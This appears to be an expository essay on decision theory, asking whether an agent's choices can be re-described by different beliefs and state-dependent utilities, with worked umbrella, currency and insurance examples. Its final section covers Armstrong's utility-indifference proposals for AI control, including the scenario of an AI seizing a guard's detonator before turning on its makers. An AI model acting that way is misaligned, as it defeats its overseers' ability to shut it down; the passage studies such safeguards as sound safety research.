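# Can a utility-maximising agent be re-described as pursuing a different objective with altered beliefs?

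## Beliefs, utilities and what a re-description must preserve

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices depend, or should depend, on what the agent believes and wants. Its standard model, expected utility theory, assigns each outcome a probability, which measures how likely it is, and a utility, which measures how good it is. The calculation uses only the product of the two. Someone who carries an umbrella may hate getting wet or may expect rain, and we can't tell which from that choice alone.

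Suppose an agent maximises one utility function. Could an observer account for all its choices by describing it as maximising a different utility function with false beliefs? The question matters to anyone who hopes to infer beliefs from behaviour. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) traces that hope to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability.

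### Expected utility

A *state* is a complete way the world might be, as far as it matters to the choice and the agent does not yet know it. An *outcome* is what the agent ends up with. An *act* is an option, which the theory treats as a rule that gives an outcome for each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates all three with a walker who has to decide whether to bring an umbrella:

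| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over states, of each state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome there. For an act f, with probabilities p and utilities u:

EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s))

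Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it.

The course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that "expected" is a slightly misleading word. It gives the example of a forager who is 80 per cent sure that a mushroom is a tasty paddy straw (utility +1) and 20 per cent sure that it is a death cap (−100). Eating it has an expected utility of −19.2, even though neither outcome has that utility. The figure is an average weighted by probability, and here the death cap dominates it despite being less likely.

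Utility scales have no natural zero. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, show how to build such a scale for someone who would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and to Bangkok than to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff at which she likes a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as much as Bangkok. Suppose that chance is 3/4, so Bangkok gets 3/4. If Amsterdam is instead assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4, although her preferences are the same. The new scale is the old one times 4, plus 1. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is a *positive affine transformation*, and it never alters which act has the higher expected utility. Two agents whose utilities differ only in this way do not have different objectives in any interesting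 sense.

Other changes can alter the choice even when they preserve the order of the outcomes. Suppose the walker's utilities are 4 (encumbered), 2 (wet) and 8 (free) instead of 5, 0 and 10. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so this walker, who minds rain less, goes out without one.

### From preferences to numbers

An observer can hope to learn which acts an agent prefers to which, but cannot directly observe the agent's probabilities and utilities. A *representation theorem* gives conditions on preferences, called axioms, and shows that if an agent's preferences meet them, there exist a probability function and a utility function such that the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when f has the higher expected utility.

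Nearly every version includes two axioms. Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. Steele and Stefánsson give a familiar defence of transitivity: someone who violates it by preferring A to C will swap A for B, then B for C, and then give up C plus some money to get A back. They also warn that many economists use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, while most philosophers use it to mean a judgement that explains the choice. The re-description question, as posed above, is about choices.

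John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem of this kind in 1944 for lotteries with known probabilities, so only the utilities had to be found. Savage's 1954 theorem uses bets to find the probabilities as well. In one such bet, an agent chooses whether to receive the better of two prizes if it rains or if it doesn't, and it gets the worse prize otherwise. If it prefers to receive the better prize when it rains, it treats rain as more likely than no rain.

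For this to work, Savage had to assume that prizes are *constant outcomes*, meaning that each is worth the same in every state. A swimsuit is not a constant outcome, because its owner values it more if her friends are going to the beach than if they are going to the tennis courts. The usual fix, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility, is to describe outcomes more finely, for example as "a swimsuit at the beach". But Savage also needs, for every outcome, an act that produces it in all states, so there would have to be an act that gets her to the beach with a swimsuit even in a state where the whole party is at the tennis courts. The alternative is to let the same outcome be worth different amounts in different states, which makes the utility function *state-dependent*.

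A representation theorem proves that a suitable pair of functions exists, but not that the agent really has those beliefs and desires. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, observed that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if the rule for combining them with utilities changes too. The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through his example, which replaces every probability p with 9p + 1, multiplies it by the outcome's utility, and subtracts that utility once before adding up the results. In the umbrella case, rain then gets 6.4 and no rain 4.6. Taking the umbrella scores 45 and leaving it scores 36, nine times the old figures and in the same order. Steele and Stefánsson concede the general point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, but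 hold that inference to the best explanation favours reading the expected-utility pair as the agent's actual beliefs and desires. That reply helps less when both rival descriptions are expected-utility pairs with proper probabilities.

### The reweighting identity

Such rivals are easy to produce, and Baccelli sets out the recipe. Start from p and u. Take any other probability function q and, in each state s, multiply the utility of every outcome by p(s)/q(s). Then for every act f:

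Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s))

*Reweighting* means changing the probabilities of the states and rescaling utility within each state so that the product of probability and utility is unchanged. The q(s) cancels in each term, so every act keeps its expected utility and the ranking of acts stays the same.

We can check this with the umbrella example by setting the probability of rain under q to 0.2. The multiplier is then 0.6/0.2 = 3 for rain and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for no rain.

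| | Rain (probability 0.2) | No rain (probability 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 15 | dry but encumbered: 2.5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 5 |

Taking the umbrella gives 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5, and leaving it gives 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4, the same totals as before. With the new probabilities but the old utilities, taking it would score 5 and leaving it would score 8.

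The second table describes a walker who thinks rain is unlikely but gives outcomes in the rain six times the weight of the same outcomes in dry weather. Being dry but encumbered is now worth 15 if it rains and 2.5 if it doesn't, so the reweighted utility function depends on the state, unlike the original.

Baccelli assumes that p and q both give every state a positive probability. Without that assumption, q must still give a positive probability to every state that p does, or the fraction's denominator is zero. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* also allows states to which p gives zero probability and places no restriction on the utilities there, which works only if q also gives those states zero. If q gives such a state a positive probability, all outcomes in it must have the same utility, or a state that the agent had ruled out will affect the ranking.

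### Which half comes first

In reweighting, we start with the new beliefs and look for a utility function that preserves the agent's choices. One always exists if we set aside zero probabilities and let utility vary from state to state. In re-description, we start with the new objective and look for beliefs that would lead an agent with that objective to make the same choices. The two problems are easy to confuse because both trade belief against value, but being able to solve one doesn't guarantee that the other has a solution.

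Fixing the new objective first and then choosing beliefs to fit it leaves fewer numbers to adjust. In the umbrella case, a state-dependent utility function has six, one for each of three outcomes in each of two states, while beliefs about the weather have only the probability of rain, r. Adjusting r can sometimes be enough. Suppose an observer claims that our walker is the hardier one, with utilities 4, 2 and 8, and has the forecast wrong. The hardier walker takes the umbrella when 4 is greater than 2r + 8(1 − r), which holds for any r above 2/3. At r = 0.75, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of only 3.5, so the hardier walker takes it, as the original walker does.

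Now let the observer insist that the walker wants free hands and cares about nothing else. No belief about the weather will make that walker pick up an umbrella. The observer could still claim that the walker is confused about umbrellas, and thinks that picking one up is a way of leaving it at home. This is *relabelling*: changing the agent's supposed beliefs about which outcomes its acts bring about, so that its choices serve another objective. (A later case, of a man and a tiger, takes the move further.)

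### How much the new description has to get right

Whether a re-description works also depends on how much of the agent's behaviour it has to reproduce.

The most lenient standard requires a re-description to preserve only a single choice. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, a post on an online forum, describes two billionaires who both begin to fund research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. April has come to think the research 10 per cent likely to work, and values success as much as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn thinks it 0.001 per cent likely to work, but values success as much as saving 100 trillion lives. Both therefore expect the equivalent of 1 billion lives saved, and an observer can't tell from their grants which of them changed her mind about the facts and which about morality. A small side bet at twenty to one that the research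 will work would distinguish them. If they value the winnings in the ordinary way, April would accept the bet and Autumn would decline it.

A more demanding standard is that a re-description preserve the ranking of every act in some stated set. Two belief-and-utility pairs are *behaviourally equivalent* over a set of acts if they rank those acts in the same order. For Savage, the set contains every possible assignment of outcomes to states, which makes nine acts in the umbrella example, some of them odd. One is to rely on a stall that hires out umbrellas when rain starts, which leaves the walker dry but encumbered in rain, and dry and free otherwise. Another is to take a covered path where the sprinklers run only in fine weather, which leaves the walker dry and free in rain, and wet otherwise. The original walker prefers the stall, by an expected utility of 7 to 6. The hardy pessimist, who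 puts the probability of rain at 0.75, prefers the sprinklers, by 6.5 to 5. Changing the probability of rain, r, does not help, because the hardier walker prefers the stall only if r is below 0.6 and takes the umbrella only if r is above 2/3. This example shows that a re-description can match a choice without matching the ranking, but not that every alternative objective would fail.

When an expected-utility maximiser hears a forecast, it revises its probabilities by Bayes's rule, raising those of the states that made the forecast likely and lowering the rest. A re-described agent that chose as the original did before the forecast may choose differently afterwards. One may therefore also require that, if the re-described agent starts from its false beliefs and revises them by the same rule on the same evidence, it still chooses as the original agent does.

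The walker cannot change the weather, but some acts do influence the states. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise about a student who draws up a table with "will pass" and "won't pass" as its two states, and notices that not studying is more fun in both columns. The table leaves out the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Philosophers call this *act-state dependence*, and economists call it moral hazard. Each act f then has its own probabilities p_f, and an observer who wants to replace them needs a q_f for each act. Baccelli points out that the multiplier p_f(s)/q_f(s) will then generally differ between acts, so an outcome's utility would depend on the act that led to it as well as on the state.

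## A bettor paid in dollars or in yen

In the umbrella example, the reweighted description needed utilities that change with the weather. An observer could exclude that description by requiring a utility function that does not vary with the state. But *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, gives an example in which two observers both impose this requirement and still infer different probabilities for the same person.

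### The same bets in two currencies

A bettor does not know which of three exchange rates will hold tomorrow. A dollar will buy 100 yen in state 1, 125 yen in state 2 and 150 yen in state 3. Bets can pay in either currency, and she can exchange her winnings at tomorrow's rate, so in state 2 a prize of 12,500 yen is worth the same to her as $100. For simplicity, suppose that twice the money is always worth twice as much to her.

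The first observer offers her bets in dollars. She is indifferent between three tickets, which pay $100 in state 1, state 2 and state 3 respectively. If $100 is worth the same to her in every state, she would favour one ticket only if she thought its state more likely, so her indifference means she gives each state a probability of 1/3.

The second observer offers her bets in yen. She now prefers a ticket for 10,000 yen in state 1 to one for 10,000 yen in state 3, which is sensible enough, since 10,000 yen will fetch $100 in state 1 and only $66.67 in state 3. To make her indifferent between the three tickets, the observer has to raise the prize to 12,500 yen in state 2 and 15,000 yen in state 3. If a yen is worth the same to her in every state, her probabilities q must satisfy

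100 · q(1) = 125 · q(2) = 150 · q(3)

The probabilities must be in the proportions 1/100 : 1/125 : 1/150, or 15 : 12 : 10, and add up to 1, so they are 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen per dollar | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| Probability if dollars are the constant outcome | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| Probability if yen are the constant outcome | 0.4054 | 0.3243 | 0.2703 |

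It might seem that we could catch one of the observers out by asking the bettor how many yen she would take today for a dollar, to be handed over tomorrow in both cases. Someone who thinks the three rates equally likely should surely want their average, which is 125. But the first observer doesn't predict that. On the dollar description, a promise of one yen is worth

1/3 × (1/100 + 1/125 + 1/150) = $0.008222

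so a dollar is worth 1/0.008222 = 121.62 yen. On the yen description, a dollar is worth

0.4054 × 100 + 0.3243 × 125 + 0.2703 × 150 = 121.62 yen

The figure of 125 belongs to a third person, who thinks the rates equally likely and for whom the yen is the constant outcome.

The two observers agree about every bet. Suppose a bet pays the equivalent of d₁, d₂ and d₃ dollars in the three states. The first observer values it at (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/3 dollars. The second converts each amount into yen and weights it by q. Since q(s) times the exchange rate is 40.54 in every state, the second observer's value is 40.54 × (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) yen, which is always 121.62 times the first observer's figure. For example, a ticket for $100 in state 1 is worth $33.33 or 4,054 yen, while a ticket for 13,000 yen in state 3 is worth $28.89 or 3,514 yen. Both observers predict that she will take the first ticket.

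This is reweighting again. In the yen description, a dollar has a utility of 100, 125 or 150, depending on the state. Dividing these utilities by 121.62 gives the multipliers p(s)/q(s), which are 0.822, 1.028 and 1.233.

New information does not help tell the two descriptions apart either. Suppose the bettor learns that state 3 will not occur. By Bayes's rule, the dollar probabilities become 1/2 and 1/2, and the yen probabilities become 5/9 and 4/9. Under both descriptions, the bettor now values the dollar at 111.11 yen. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) makes the general point that two such starting points lead to different revised probabilities but the same preferences over acts.

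### In what sense the probability is unique

This seems to conflict with Savage's theorem, which decision theorists usually describe as yielding exactly one probability function. Five of Savage's seven postulates require that the agent can rank all acts consistently, that its preference between two acts does not depend on states in which they have the same outcome, that it is not indifferent to everything, and that the ranking meets two technical conditions. The other two, P3 and P4, are meant to make outcomes behave like constants.

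P3 requires that an agent who prefers one outcome to another have that preference in every state that matters to its choices. Karni and Schmeidler's example of a violation is someone strolling in the park who prefers having an umbrella if it rains and not having one if it's sunny. P4 requires that changing the prize not change which event the agent's bets imply is more likely. If the agent would rather bet on event F than on event G when the prize is $100, it must also prefer to bet on F when the prize is $25.

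Karni and Schmeidler construct a life-insurance case that satisfies P3 and breaks P4. A man is risk-neutral about money he will have while alive and risk-averse about money he will leave behind, so his utility from a sum is the sum itself if he is alive and its square root if he is dead. Let F be an event with probability 1/20 in which he is alive, and G an event with probability 1/3 in which he is dead. With a prize of $100, betting on F has an expected utility of 100/20 = 5 and betting on G has 10/3 ≈ 3.33, so he bets on F. With a prize of $25, the expected utilities are 1.25 for F and about 1.67 for G, so he bets on G.

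His change of attitude violates P4 because the shape of his utility function differs between life and death. A change of scale alone would not violate it. If his utility were the square root of the prize in both cases, but doubled after death, the doubling would affect large and small prizes alike. He would bet exactly like a man whose utility stayed the same but who thought the odds of death were twice as high.

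The dollar and yen descriptions differ only in scale. The bettor's choices conform to P3 and P4 whether the outcomes are sums of dollars or sums of yen. They violate P3 only if someone puts both currencies into one list of supposedly constant outcomes, because she prefers 12,000 yen to $100 in state 1, where the yen will be worth $120, but prefers $100 to 12,000 yen in state 3, where the yen will be worth $80. The observer must therefore decide which outcomes are constant before applying the postulates, and the bettor's choices satisfy them whichever currency the observer picks.

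F. J. Anscombe and Robert Aumann's simpler theorem of 1963 has the same gap. In each state, an act yields a lottery with known chances, such as a bet on a roulette wheel. Their counterpart of P3 requires the agent to rank these lotteries the same way in every state that matters. The bettor ranks dollar lotteries the same way whatever the exchange rate, and does the same with yen lotteries. Grant and Karni point out in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* (2002) that a condition of this kind requires only that the utility functions for different states be positive affine transformations of one another. No axiom supports the further step of making them identical.

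The theorems establish that, once the constant outcomes are chosen, only one probability function is compatible with a utility function that is the same in every state. Choosing different constant outcomes gives different probabilities. Suppose a voucher is worth $1.50 in state 1, $0.90 in state 2 and $0.60 in state 3. If the voucher is the constant outcome, the bettor's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For any set of positive probabilities, there is a voucher that produces them. Baccelli (2021) concludes in *Expected Utility in 3D* that an observer could credit every agent who satisfies Savage's postulates with the same beliefs, for instance that all states are equally likely, however differently those agents behave.

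Ramsey's older method has the same problem. He began with an "ethically neutral" event, one that the agent does not care about for its own sake. Some of his followers test for such an event by swapping the stakes. If, for every x and y, the agent is indifferent between winning x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and winning y if it happens and x if it doesn't, they assign the event a probability of one half. Baccelli replies that the test assumes what it is meant to establish, since an event with a probability of 1/3 will also pass if prizes are worth twice as much when it happens. For our bettor, the result also depends on the currency. If we tell her that state 2 is ruled out, states 1 and 3 pass the test with dollar stakes and fail it with yen.

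Currencies make the arithmetic easy, but tastes can have the same effect. Grant and Karni imagine an advertising agent who envies his client. He thinks high, moderate and low demand for her concert equally likely, but money means 1.5 times as much to him when demand is moderate as when it is high, and 2.5 times as much when it is low and she does badly. An observer who assumes that his utility does not depend on demand will infer probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and so mistake his envy for pessimism about ticket sales. (In their story the mistake costs the client money, because the agent's choice of campaign affects demand and she has designed his pay around the wrong figures.)

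For some purposes, it is enough to fix the probabilities by convention. Karni and Schmeidler propose scaling utility so that, at the agent's present wealth, an extra dollar is worth the same in every state. The resulting probabilities restore Kenneth Arrow's result that a risk-averse investor will put some money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return exceeds that of a safe one. Karni and Schmeidler warn that these probabilities need not represent the investor's beliefs. The probabilities can also change when her wealth does. Scaling by yen instead would change the probabilities but not which bets she should take.

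### From insurance to the general problem

Economists met state-dependent utility largely through insurance, because the events people insure against often change what money is worth to them. Jacques Drèze was working on the subject by 1961. Arrow, writing about insurance in 1974, took the probabilities of the states as objectively given and claimed that observation cannot uniquely separate tastes from beliefs once preferences depend on the state. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, report this claim and add that the claim depends on how far one can reasonably restrict behaviour.

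Aumann raised the difficulty in a 1971 letter to Savage. A man loves his wife, who faces an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. Offered a choice between $100 if she survives and $100 if a coin lands heads, he bets on her survival, because the money would mean little to him without her. Savage's method then implies that he thinks her survival is more likely than heads. Savage replied that one could still imagine constant outcomes, for example that the wife dies in the medical sense but is returned to her husband in good health. This reply did not end the discussion, and *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) still uses a version of the case, in which the husband is the patient and his wife's beliefs are unknown.

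In 1987 the statistician Herman Rubin started from weak axioms of rational choice and derived a single function of outcome and state, in which probability and utility are already multiplied together. He argued that, in general, an agent's preferences do not determine a unique way to separate the two. Karni later described state-independent utility as a convention that the axioms do not imply. The result is now routine. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that choices between acts fail to identify beliefs even when a description with state-independent utility exists, and *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a model that fixes neither belief nor utility.

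### Savage's small worlds

Savage had come close to the problem in 1954. Nobody can list every way the world might be, so he let agents reason about a "small world" that groups together many states of the full, or "grand", world. A small world treats some things as outcomes even though they are still uncertain in the grand world. Someone choosing between raffles, for example, may treat a car as an outcome. But the car's worth depends on the price of petrol, the owner's eyesight and much else, so in the grand world owning it is an act.

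He then found that a small world could satisfy all his postulates and still give events the wrong probabilities, meaning ones that differ from their probabilities in the grand world. He called such a small world a pseudo-microcosm. He thought one was unlikely to mislead anyone, but admitted that he had no workable test for telling it from a genuine microcosm.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane interpret this anomaly as another case of state-dependent utility, and the two currencies illustrate how it arises. Suppose the constant outcomes are sums of dollars in the grand world and sums of yen in the small world. In the grand world, "10,000 yen" is an act that yields $100, $80 or $66.67 depending on the state, but in the small world it is a constant. The small world satisfies Savage's postulates, yet the probability of state 1 is 0.4054 there and 1/3 in the grand world.

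If the grand world's constant outcomes had been yen, the dollar version would have been the pseudo-microcosm. Describing the world more fully therefore helps only if we arrive at outcomes that really are constant, and preferences in the grand world can't establish that any more than preferences in the small one could. (Whether anything does make an outcome constant is a question about what preferences are.)

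### What reweighting cannot change

So far, we seem able to attribute almost any beliefs to the agent, but we have much less freedom in choosing its objective. In the first section, the hardier walker made the same choice about the umbrella as the original walker but ranked a larger set of acts differently. A theorem explains why the rankings differed and shows which other objectives would also fail to reproduce the original ranking.

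Let there be finitely many states, and let an act assign to each state a lottery with known chances over outcomes. Every such act is available. A state is *non-null* if changing what an act yields in that state alone can change the act's place in the ranking, and we suppose there are at least two of them. Write U(x, s) for the utility of outcome x in state s. If (p, U) and (q, V) rank all acts alike, then in every non-null state

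V(x, s) = a(s) · U(x, s) + b(s), with a(s) > 0

In other words, V must be a positive affine transformation of U within each such state, though a(s) and b(s) may differ from state to state.

The proof compares two ways of scoring the same acts. Let W(f) be the expected utility of act f under (p, U), and Z(f) its expected utility under (q, V). Suppose the agent prefers act g to act h. For any act f ranked between them, there is a chance t at which the agent is indifferent between f and a mixture that yields g with chance t and h otherwise. This t depends only on the agent's ranking. Expected utility is linear in chances, so W(f) lies a fraction t of the way from W(h) to W(g), and Z(f) lies the same fraction of the way from Z(h) to Z(g). A similar argument covers acts outside that range. So Z = c · W + k, where c is positive because g scores higher than h under both W and Z.

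Next take two acts that differ only in state s, where one yields x and the other yields y. Subtracting their scores removes k and everything that happens in other states:

q(s) · [V(x, s) − V(y, s)] = c · p(s) · [U(x, s) − U(y, s)]

If s is non-null, the right-hand side is nonzero for some x and y, so q(s) must also be nonzero. Dividing by q(s) gives the result, with a(s) = c · p(s)/q(s). In their 1980 paper, Karni and Schmeidler take the central step, that Z and W can differ only by a common multiplier and a constant for each state, from earlier work by Peter Fishburn.

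With lotteries available, the argument would work even if only one state were non-null. When outcomes are plain sums of money, it needs a second non-null state against which to measure changes in utility in the first. Suppose that raising a prize in state 1 from $0 to $10 exactly makes up for some loss in state 2, and that raising it from $10 to $25 makes up for the same loss. Any description that fits the bettor's preferences must treat those two increases as equal steps in utility. With only one non-null state, no such comparison is possible, and any utility function that rises with money will fit. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, gives a version of the uniqueness result for continuous utility when at least three states matter.

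The theorem also implies that probabilities are unique in the way Savage's readers rely on. If neither U nor V varies with the state, then a(s) must be the same number in every non-null state, so p and q are proportional there. Null states get probability zero under both descriptions, because with a non-constant utility function that is the same in every state, any state with positive probability would affect preferences. Since p and q each sum to 1, they are equal.

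Because a(s) is positive, reweighting cannot turn a maximiser of something into a minimiser of it. A minimiser's utility function would be −U, which would require a(s) = −1. If the bettor prefers $100 to nothing in each of states 1, 2 and 3, an observer cannot re-describe her as wanting to be as poor as possible, whatever beliefs about exchange rates the observer ascribes to her. Null states are the exception, since an observer may ascribe any tastes to the agent in states that it has ruled out.

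On the original walker's scale, being dry but encumbered (5) is halfway between being wet (0) and being dry and free (10). On the hardier walker's scale, being dry but encumbered (4) is only a third of the way from being wet (2) to being dry and free (8). Positive affine transformations preserve these proportions, so once lotteries are on offer, no belief about rain can make the two walkers' preferences match.

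Baccelli concludes that choices leave beliefs essentially unidentified but largely identify desires. In every non-null state, all the rival descriptions rank outcomes, and differences between outcomes, in the same way. For money, they also give the same value of −u″/u′, the standard measure of risk aversion. An observer with access to the full set of acts can therefore revise how much is at stake in each state, but not the agent's tastes within that state.

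The constant b(s) also remains free. In a second version of Grant and Karni's story, envy adds 0 to the advertising agent's satisfaction when demand is high, 1 when it is moderate and 2 when it is low, whatever he is paid. This time his bets on demand reveal his probabilities correctly, but they don't reveal that he enjoys his client's failures, because in each state the constant is the same for every act and so drops out of every comparison.

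### Asking about prizes and states together

Ordinary bets cannot distinguish the dollar description from the yen description, so a remedy needs other evidence. Karni and Schmeidler (1980) propose asking about *prize-state lotteries*, which assign stated chances to pairs, each made up of a prize and a state. In their example, a football fan chooses between the stadium and the television. One such lottery gives her a 15 per cent chance of sitting in the stadium in the rain and an 85 per cent chance of sitting there in fine weather. Because the chances are given, her own opinion about the weather doesn't affect her answers, so they can reveal what each prize is worth to her in each state.

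A *consistency axiom* links these answers to her ordinary preferences by requiring her tastes to be the same in both. Suppose two prize-state lotteries give each state the same positive chance and differ only in what happens if it rains. If rain is a state she takes seriously, her preference between the lotteries must agree with her preference between the corresponding acts.

Within each state, her ordinary preferences and her hypothetical ones rank the same lotteries in the same way, so the function representing her ordinary preferences equals the hypothetical one multiplied by a positive number c(s), plus a constant. Only the ordinary function includes her probability for the state, so dividing each c(s) by the sum of c over all states gives that probability, p(s). Karni and Schmeidler prove that this probability is unique as long as she cares, in every state, which prize she gets. When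 a state never affects her choices, their method also shows whether she thinks it impossible or is indifferent between all the prizes in it.

In 1983 Karni and Schmeidler, with Karl Vind, showed that a smaller set of questions is enough. The agent only has to say how she would rank acts if she held one particular set of probabilities. Wakker extends their result to sums of money, which requires a stronger consistency axiom. Almost everyone prefers more money to less in every state, so we learn very little from agreement about the order of prizes. Wakker therefore requires the actual and hypothetical preferences to agree about the sizes of trade-offs as well.

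We can distinguish the two descriptions by asking the bettor how many yen they would want for a dollar if they thought the three exchange rates equally likely.

| | Dollars constant | Yen constant |
|---|---|---|
| Actual price of a dollar | 121.62 yen | 121.62 yen |
| Price if she thought the rates equally likely | 121.62 yen | 125 yen |
| $100 in state 1 or $100 in state 3, on the same supposition | indifferent | prefers state 3 |

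If a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, she already thinks the rates equally likely, so the supposition changes nothing. If a yen is worth the same to her in every state, the supposition raises her probability for state 3, where a dollar buys the most yen, and she now prefers $100 in that state to $100 in state 1. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) calls this relation a duality, meaning that finding out an agent's beliefs is the same task as finding out how much more an extra unit of money is worth to the agent in one state than in another.

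The obvious objection is that the choices are hypothetical. The original method may require the football fan to compare sitting in the stadium in the rain with watching at home while the sun shines. Karni and Schmeidler concede that it is hard to imagine anyone actually facing that choice. They reply that people do sometimes choose between different probabilities of the same state, as when a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land, and that Savage's constant acts are open to the same objection. The second reply seems weak to me as a defence of either method, since both would still rely on options that nobody can choose.

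An observer who watches only the bettor's choices could not tell whether a forecast had persuaded her that the rates are equally likely, although that possibility makes the 1983 version look more practical. Suppose she receives a forecast that is 1.25 times as probable in state 2 as in state 1, and 1.5 times as probable in state 3. If yen are constant for her, Bayes's rule changes her probabilities from 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703 to 1/3 each. If dollars are constant, the same forecast changes them from 1/3 each to 0.267, 0.333 and 0.4. In both cases she now wants 125 yen for a dollar. To interpret that price, the observer would need to know which probabilities she had arrived at, which was the original question.

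The supposition therefore has to stay hypothetical, and the evidence has to be what she says she would do. Some theorists accept this. Baccelli cites Robert Nau's view that true probabilities make sense only as a primitive notion, which people reveal through unsubstantiated verbal reports. Others seek evidence from agents who can influence which state occurs. *Belief identification by proxy* notes that most proposed solutions need data beyond ordinary choices, and that none has become standard, largely because such data are complex and cumbersome.

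## An AI whose utility function is changed in place of its beliefs

The two observers of the bettor were trying to infer beliefs she already had, but a designer can choose which beliefs and utility function to give an agent. *Utility vs Probability* (2015), by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers a designer who wants an AI to act as if some event X were more likely than the AI believes, for instance as if the odds of X had doubled. Giving the AI a false belief might achieve this, but Armstrong thought that dangerous, partly because the belief might not last. He proposed leaving the AI's probabilities alone and doubling its utility in every world where X happens.

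### Two ways to make X count double

The odds of X are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An event with a probability of 0.5 has odds of 1, and doubling the odds raises its probability to 2/3.

Suppose the AI is choosing between two acts and cannot affect whether X happens. Write ¬X for X not happening. Let d be the first act's lead over the second in expected utility if X happens, and e its lead if X doesn't happen (either may be negative). The AI prefers the first act when this sum is positive:

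P(X) · d + P(¬X) · e

Doubling the odds multiplies P(X) by 2 and then divides both probabilities by Ω = 2P(X) + P(¬X), so that they still add up to 1. The sum becomes

[2P(X) · d + P(¬X) · e] / Ω

If the designer doubles the utilities in the X-worlds instead, the first act's lead there grows from d to 2d, and the sum is

P(X) · 2d + P(¬X) · e

This is the previous expression without the division by Ω. Since Ω is positive and the same for all acts, leaving it out never changes which act has the highest value.

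For example, let P(X) be 0.5. Act A has utility 10 if X happens and 0 otherwise, while act B has utility 4 if X happens and 8 otherwise.

| | Pays if X | Pays if ¬X | Original AI | Odds of X doubled | Utility in X-worlds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 6.67 | 10 |
| Act B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.33 | 8 |

The original AI picks B, and after either change it picks A. The figures in the last column are Ω = 1.5 times those in the column before. Apart from that common factor, this is the reweighting identity again. Halving utility in the ¬X-worlds would have worked equally well.

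Utility scales have no natural zero, but doubling the utilities in the X-worlds favours A by the same margin wherever the zero is set. Suppose we first add 10 to every utility, so that A has a utility of 20 in the X-worlds and 10 elsewhere, and B has 14 and 18. Doubling in the X-worlds then gives A an expected utility of 25 and B one of 23, so A is still better by 2. Armstrong explains that only the difference in utility between the acts matters, and doubling increases A's lead over B in the X-worlds from 6 to 12 with either zero.

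### Multiplying by zero

The designer can also use factors other than 2. If the designer multiplies utility in the X-worlds by zero, nothing that happens there can affect the AI's choice, so it behaves as if X were impossible. In the example, A scores 0 and B scores 4. If the designer instead multiplies utility in the ¬X-worlds by zero, the AI behaves as if X were certain, and A scores 5 and B scores 2. Armstrong presents two of his earlier ideas, "utility indifference" and "false miracles", as these limiting cases, in which the odds of X go to zero or to infinity.

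In the case of false miracles, X is some freak physical event that the AI can't affect, and the AI receives a fixed utility c unless X occurs. If u(f|X) is the expected utility of act f when X occurs, the act's overall expected utility is

P(¬X) · c + P(X) · u(f|X)

The first term is the same for every act, and P(X) only scales the second, so the AI does whatever would be best if X occurred. Suppose the chance of X is one in a million. Ignoring the fixed term, act A has an expected utility of 0.00001 and act B has 0.000004. The AI therefore chooses A, although it knows that A will almost certainly get it nothing extra.

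Armstrong (2010), in the older paper *Utility indifference*, imagines a person who guards an AI with their finger on a detonator. An AI that objects to being blown up has a reason to take control of the detonator before it turns on its makers. An AI that doesn't care whether the explosives go off would find taking control an unnecessary complication, so the explosives would probably still work when needed. Armstrong links the detonation to a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, and makes the AI indifferent to whether X happens.

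His 2010 method adds a constant to the AI's utility. For each possible history up to the moment of X, he takes the AI's expected utility if X happens and if it doesn't, and adjusts the utility of worlds where X happens by the difference. After act A, these figures are 10 and 0, so the worlds where X happens lose 10. After act B, they are 4 and 8, so those worlds gain 4. A now scores 0 and B scores 8, as they would for an agent sure that X would not happen.

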